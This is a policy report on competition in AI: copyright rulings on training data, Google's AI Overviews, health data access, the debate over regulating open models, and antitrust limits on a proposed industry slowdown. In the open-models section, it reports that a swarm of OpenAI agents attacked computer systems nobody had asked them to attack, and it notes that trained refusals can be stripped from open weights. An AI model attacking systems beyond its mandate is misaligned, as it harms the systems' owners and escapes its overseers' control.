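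Lowery (2024), in *Submission of David Lowery*, argued that copyright is a "natural brake on monopoly" because it makes large companies pay for their inputs and lets startups bid for the same works. Microsoft had told the Copyright Office that a consent requirement would leave AI to the few companies able to run large licensing programmes. Lowery thought Microsoft's sudden concern for startups was a smokescreen. He drew on the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who opposes early antitrust action in AI but supports strong intellectual property rights.

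As evidence, Lowery compared music and video streaming. Music services benefit from a compulsory licence, and their market is concentrated. He put YouTube's share above 50 percent and Spotify's at about 30 percent. Video services negotiate their own rights and compete hard. But they also make exclusive shows, and many households pay for several services, so the licensing rules may not explain the difference.

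Lowery also expected rights to go to the bidder with the best idea. But a dominant company may outbid a rival that has a better idea, because it can afford to pay more to keep the rival out than the rival can earn by getting in.

Slater's worry depends partly on the structure of the fee for licensing data. A flat fee of $100 million would inconvenience Google but stop most startups. A fee of 2 percent of revenue would cost a new company almost nothing until it had customers. However, neither fee would give a startup Google's scans. Slater's best example is about the cost of copying books, which exists even where copying is legal.

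### Copyright rulings since the workshop

Courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, whose views do not bind the courts, published a report on AI training. The Office concluded that some training uses may be fair and others may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. It preferred to let voluntary licensing develop, and it encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance on how antitrust law applies to collective licences.

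The following month, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies on training, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning it used them for a very different purpose. He did not extend that ruling to Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He suggested that authors with better evidence could often win, since models might flood the market with competing books, a theory lawyers call market dilution.

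Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). That is roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. The settlement is a poor guide to what a training licence is worth because the authors were by then suing over the piracy, though Mills calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a printed book and scans it owes the author nothing more.

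Copyright owners won the first appeal on September 29, 2026, when the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points in each court opinion. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Ross's contractors used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, and matched each question with passages from real opinions. The case covered 2,243 headnotes.

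Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court looked at what the training was for. Both companies used headnotes to help people find law, and Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross also could have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

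The ruling may not help authors who are suing chatbot makers, because Ross's system only returned existing passages and did not generate text. A chatbot maker can argue that its product does far more than replace the books in its training data. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect the reasoning to come up in pending AI cases almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

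The case also gives Slater a better example than Google's scans. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A large publisher had used copyright to stop a startup that was winning some of its customers. Lowery could answer that Ross should have written its own questions.

By then the Justice Department had sided with the developers. On September 1, 2026, it told the federal court in New York hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI that training language models is fair use, according to Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. It added that outputs might still infringe. The department said that requiring paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also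 called market dilution "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The filing surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*.

The filing is hard to reconcile with Kanter's earlier speech. Speaking for part of the same department, he said that creators "must be properly compensated". His monopsony argument will have little force if the court accepts the filing's position.

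The court doesn't have to accept the department's position. Ross told the Philadelphia court about the department's filing, and Thomson Reuters objected, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost less than a month after the department filed. As of November 5, 2026, US courts had still not settled the wider question, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

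### Google and the publishers

Google comes closest to being the lone buyer Kanter described. In May 2024 it launched AI Overviews across the United States, using text from other websites to answer searches at the top of the results page. The News/Media Alliance complained that publishers had no effective way to keep their articles out of these answers without also leaving Google's search results. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects its pages, and lose fairly little, but blocking Google's search crawler may lose it a large share of its readers.

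Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, made this argument in an antitrust suit it filed against Google in September 2025. Penske said Google had once sent it traffic in exchange for the right to index its pages, and now used its search monopoly to demand content for AI answers as well. Penske claimed these answers reduced its traffic and revenue. Google replied that AI Overviews make search more useful and send people to a wider range of sites.

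This theory depends less on copyright than Kanter's does. Penske's bargaining power comes from its ability to block a crawler, and Penske says Google has made blocking too expensive. A court had already found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which helps Penske's case. But Penske also had to show harm to competition and not only to publishers, which is harder. Google can argue that it is improving its own product, which even a monopolist may usually do.

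### Health data

In health care, the panelists mostly complained that developers couldn't get data at all. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor, said medical algorithms don't compete on quality because buyers can't test them on the same data. Suppose one company reports that its algorithm finds 90 percent of strokes and another reports 85 percent. If they used different patients, the second algorithm may be better. Researchers who want data have to pass background checks and sign agreements, which takes a long time. Obermeyer wanted easier access so that companies would compete on "algorithm quality".

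Allison Oelschlaeger, the chief data officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, said organisations hold data back because it is valuable and because they have to protect patients' privacy. She said the government had to balance privacy against competition. She also said her agency already shares data with researchers and has worked to let patients send their records to anyone they choose, including AI developers.

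David Kizner of Viz.ai, which makes software that detects urgent medical conditions, said that access to data is not enough, because experts have to label it before an algorithm can learn from it, and labeling is slow and expensive.

The creators' panel wanted data owners to have more control, while the health panel wanted them to share more. Both positions can make sense, because a novelist may stop writing if nobody pays, but hospitals produce records whenever they treat someone. Kanter had included patients among the people whose contributions he was worried about, but the summary report includes no proposal to pay them. US privacy law generally lets hospitals and insurers sell patients' records without consent once they have removed the identifying details.

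Ben Handel, a Berkeley economist, worried about who already has the data. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought Change Healthcare, which processes claims for many insurers. Handel said this gave UnitedHealth access to its rivals' data and a way to "assess and learn about the strategies of their rivals". If Change had stayed independent, it could have used the data to build products for all of those insurers.

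Kanter's Division had already lost this argument in court. It sued in February 2022 to stop the deal, worth about $13 billion including debt. That September, Judge Carl Nichols ruled that the government had not shown that UnitedHealth was likely to misuse the data. He reasoned that UnitedHealth had internal barriers to keep rivals' information away from its insurance business, and that its data business would lose customers if they stopped trusting it. He ordered UnitedHealth to sell one Change product that competed with its own, as it had offered to do, and allowed the rest of the purchase. The government later dropped its appeal.

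Handel described what UnitedHealth could now do with its rivals' claims data, while Nichols asked what it probably would do. A court needs evidence of a company's probable conduct, which is hard to get before a merger. Misuse would also be hard to detect afterwards, because an insurer that studied its rivals' claims could simply offer better-priced plans.

The purchase also carried a security risk. In February 2024, three months before the workshop, criminals broke into Change's systems and disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country. UnitedHealth later estimated that the attack had affected the data of about 190 million people.

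## Would regulating AI models protect competition or weaken it?

According to SIEPR, the workshop's speakers agreed that open source is "critical to fostering innovation and fair competition in AI". They mostly meant open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights of their best models private, had no speakers there who might have disagreed.

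### What open models do for competition

Jayesh Govindarajan of Salesforce valued open weights because they let people with few resources build on the work of a company that has plenty.

Open models also hold down prices for customers who never use them. Suppose a business values a closed model's work at $12 per batch of documents and an open model's at $8. Several cloud companies compete to run the open model for $2, so using it would leave the business $6 better off. The closed model's developer can therefore charge at most $6 without losing the customer. With no open model, it could charge almost $12. If the open model's work were worth only $4, the limit would be $10. Open models therefore have to stay fairly close to the best closed ones to lower prices much.

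Andrew Ng was more worried that the economy could come to depend on very few model providers, and he called open source one of the best tools for stopping "a new choke point" from arising, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. If the developer of a closed model withdraws it, customers have to rebuild their products, whereas customers who have downloaded an open model can keep running it or move it to another cloud. Ng wanted governments to promote open models through what they buy.

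The benefit may not extend beyond the models themselves. Chilson predicted in *Public Interest Comment* that if everyone has good models, the value may move to compute, private data and specialised products. He was writing for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, and thought this shift would spread the gains more widely. But a few companies sell most of the compute, so some of those gains could go to Nvidia and the largest cloud providers. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, where developers download open models, adds to that concern.

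Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also wanted openness, but to help researchers. In the 2010s, he said, developers tended to publish their data, code and results, and researchers could compare systems on shared tests such as ImageNet, a public database of labelled images. By 2024 companies "guarded closely" a technology that, in his view, nobody understood. He asked developers to give researchers more access to training data and computing power.

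Open weights only partly meet that request because they let researchers test a model and look inside it but don't reveal what data went into it. Venky Ganesan of Menlo Ventures suggested that companies write down and report their own safety procedures. This would help regulators, but each company would decide what to omit.

### Marginal risk and the electric motor

The usual objection to open models is that criminals can download them too. Liang responded by asking about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing software. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find online, its marginal risk is low even if the instructions are dangerous. He told the workshop that "right now" he didn't "see substantial evidence that the marginal risk is high" compared with the benefits.

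Ng went further and argued against regulating models at all. He compared a foundation model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a dialysis machine, or guide a bomb. He said society regulates those products, not the motor, and should treat AI the same way. He joked that a spreadsheet could help make a biological weapon too.

The analogy works well for most uses of AI. The same model can summarise a novel or recommend a drug dose, and only the second use needs a medical regulator. But the analogy works badly when the model supplies the dangerous part. A bomb maker who buys a motor still needs explosives and the skill to use them. If a model can find a flaw in a company's network and write the code to exploit it, the attacker no longer needs that skill. The spreadsheet joke has the same problem, because a spreadsheet doesn't provide knowledge of biology.

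Unlike a manufacturer with a faulty motor, a developer can't recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals by training it a little more. With a closed model, the developer can block a user or fix the fault for everyone. Regulating only applications leaves the police to catch an attacker, who may be anonymous or abroad, after the attack.

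### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

David George of Andreessen Horowitz argued that new agencies and compliance requirements favour "Big Tech over Little [Tech]". Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a $5 million safety audit would take half the budget of a startup with $10 million to spend, but only 0.05% of the budget of a company with $10 billion. Like Ng, he wanted policymakers to regulate how people use models.

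He and Ganesan also worried about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape rules to suit themselves. Ganesan expected lobbyists from the largest companies to inundate any new regulator. George called some of these companies' talk about safety "a blatant attempt in a lot of cases at regulatory capture".

The California legislature was considering a bill to regulate AI models, SB 1047, which the state senate had passed nine days before the workshop. In its final form, the bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

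SB 1047 fits the argument about compliance costs poorly, because a startup that spent less than $100 million on a model would have had no obligations under it. The bill could still have hurt startups indirectly if Meta had stopped releasing open models to avoid being sued, since everyone building on those models would have been worse off. The capture theory, which holds that such rules serve the largest companies, fits even less well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, as did Ng and Andreessen Horowitz, and Anthropic gave the amended version only qualified support.

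Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, an objection close to Ng's view. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The speakers had financial interests on several sides. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Mistral, which releases open models. Liang co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing for such models. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and had joined Amazon's board the month before. Menlo Ventures had invested in Anthropic, so Ganesan's support for openness went against his firm's interest in that company.

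Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, said anyone who tries to write rules in advance for something that changes so fast is "almost always going to make mistakes". She worried that European-style regulation would slow American companies in an "arms race" with China, Courthouse News reported. She thought having several competing companies gave the United States an advantage over a country that takes direction from its government. She also admitted that as secretary of state she had been reluctant to send people doing important work to rule-making conferences, but had since decided that those meetings matter.

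Rice's argument is hard to combine with the case for open models. Chinese developers could download open American weights as easily as American startups could, so a country that mainly wants to stay ahead has a reason to keep its best models closed.

### The case for rules

Věra Jourová, then a vice president of the European Commission, said the EU writes laws either to protect people from risks or to "open markets that have been sealed" by companies too big to compete against. She saw a "narrow window" for setting rules that would let competition thrive in AI.

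Her two kinds of law affect competition differently. The EU's Digital Markets Act binds only a few very large platforms, so their challengers don't bear its costs. The AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, also apply to small companies. Jourová cited the GDPR as a success, but the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that when it took effect, websites dropped smaller technology suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

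Chamber of Progress disputed Jourová's claim that the AI Act makes it easier to develop products. It pointed to fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and to Apple's decision to withhold its AI features from Europe. That maximum applies to banned practices such as social scoring, and it is lower for small companies. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act, and released most of the features in Europe in 2025, after European customers had waited several months.

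Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted "guardrails" set by lawmakers who love competition and capitalism but watch for "the unbridled power of the army of monopolies". She said many of the best-known AI startups were partnering with the largest technology companies instead of competing with them. In her remarks, she treated regulation and antitrust enforcement as parts of the same job, whereas George thought regulation would strengthen the companies that antitrust is supposed to restrain.

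On the regulation panel, Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology complained that many standards tell companies to make AI "secure or non-discriminatory" without explaining what that means. Shared definitions and test methods would give companies of every size the same target. Small developers would probably gain the most, because they can't afford a legal team to guess what a vague rule requires. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, similarly said that the threat of liability may deter small businesses when the law is unclear.

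Goodman was also wary of licensing, in which a company or professional needs official permission to work on AI. She said nobody had found good measures of risk or capability to base a licence on, and that licensing "is a gatekeeping mechanism". The regulation panel and the investors had similar views on this.

Atur Desai of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agreed with Kanter that existing law covers AI, saying that federal consumer finance law has no exception for complex technology. He also suggested that consumers should be able to have their data sent to another company. Regulation of this kind makes entry easier, because a new lender with an AI model could assess a customer from records that only the customer's bank holds today. Shankar Ponnekanti of TrustLab proposed more detailed tests of what each model can do, so that businesses could work with several suppliers instead of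 depending on one.

Chilson doubted that governments need to require interoperability. A language model can read a website's screens as a person does, so it could connect two services even if one of them refuses to cooperate. He expected established companies to respond with legal and contractual restrictions. Courts can forbid such connections even when software makes them possible, and in November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on its site.

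Both comments asked to limit regulation rather than rule it out. Chamber of Progress wanted targeted measures where a new model adds to existing risks. Chilson wanted the FTC to advise state legislatures on how to avoid harming open models, and he praised its staff for a July 2024 statement on the benefits of open weights.

### Open models in 2026

The strongest open models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. A gap that small should hold prices down, as the speakers hoped. But this competition comes from the companies Rice wanted to beat. If the US government banned their models before American alternatives were as good, American businesses would lose much of their bargaining power with closed developers.

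Liang's judgment of marginal risk looks weaker now, at least for hacking, because a model that can carry out an attack adds more risk than one that repeats instructions from a textbook. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That is a forecast, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules he wants, but the attacks had already happened, and he said that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

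OpenAI can restrict its own agents after an incident like this. An open model with the same capabilities would be harder to control because its developer could not withdraw it after release.

None of this proves Liang was wrong in May 2024. His test is still a good one, though it may now give a different result for cyberattacks than for, say, misleading articles. One weakness is that once one open model can break into networks, a second adds little, so every later release looks safe. Defenders can also use the models to find and repair flaws, but how much that offsets the danger depends on how quickly companies install the repairs.

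A requirement to test the most expensive models for a few specified dangers would apply to only a handful of developers, so it need not burden startups. It would still restrict open models the most, because a developer whose closed model fails a test can add filters and sell it anyway, while the developer of an open model may have to keep the weights private.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance. The investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026)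 replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Carmakers and airlines do, although neither industry is easy for a startup to enter.

### May AI companies agree to slow down?

In the essay that discussed the OpenAI incident, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei also argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments later seek a global arrangement.

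Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly clearly risk violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court would not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful. Amodei's case for a joint slowdown is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument, since he says commercial rivalry makes the risks worse.

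He therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but said the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

The administration was hostile to an exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving what he called a personal opinion, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies are seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. That would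 go much further than a waiver allowing only conversations, but Amodei's plan includes limits on the pace of progress, which talking alone would not achieve.

Ferguson's suspicion makes most sense when the two requests go together. A slowdown by itself would give rivals, including the Chinese developers of open models, time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if regulation also kept newcomers out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but objected to letting the company winning it decide how to police the industry.

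Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them on September 18. They argue that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them, and that this amounted to an agreement that makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for rules or an exemption.

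The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to do something. Praising a rival's essay is not obviously a commitment, and to prove harm, the plaintiffs would need to show that products improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. The plaintiffs accept both asking for a law and acting alone.

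Companies have little official guidance on how far they may collaborate with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 whether to write new ones. Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, urged them in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* to protect joint work on safety tests, incident reports and technical standards. He would not protect agreements on price or output, or the use of safety as a pretext for a cartel. His proposal would protect rival developers who share a method for testing whether a model can hack a bank, but probably not those who agree to delay their next models.

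Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One respondent warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought guidance was safer than a statute because agencies can withdraw it when the technology changes.

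A review letter would suit shared testing well. It would be less useful for a slowdown, because it states only what the department intends to do and doesn't stop customers from suing.
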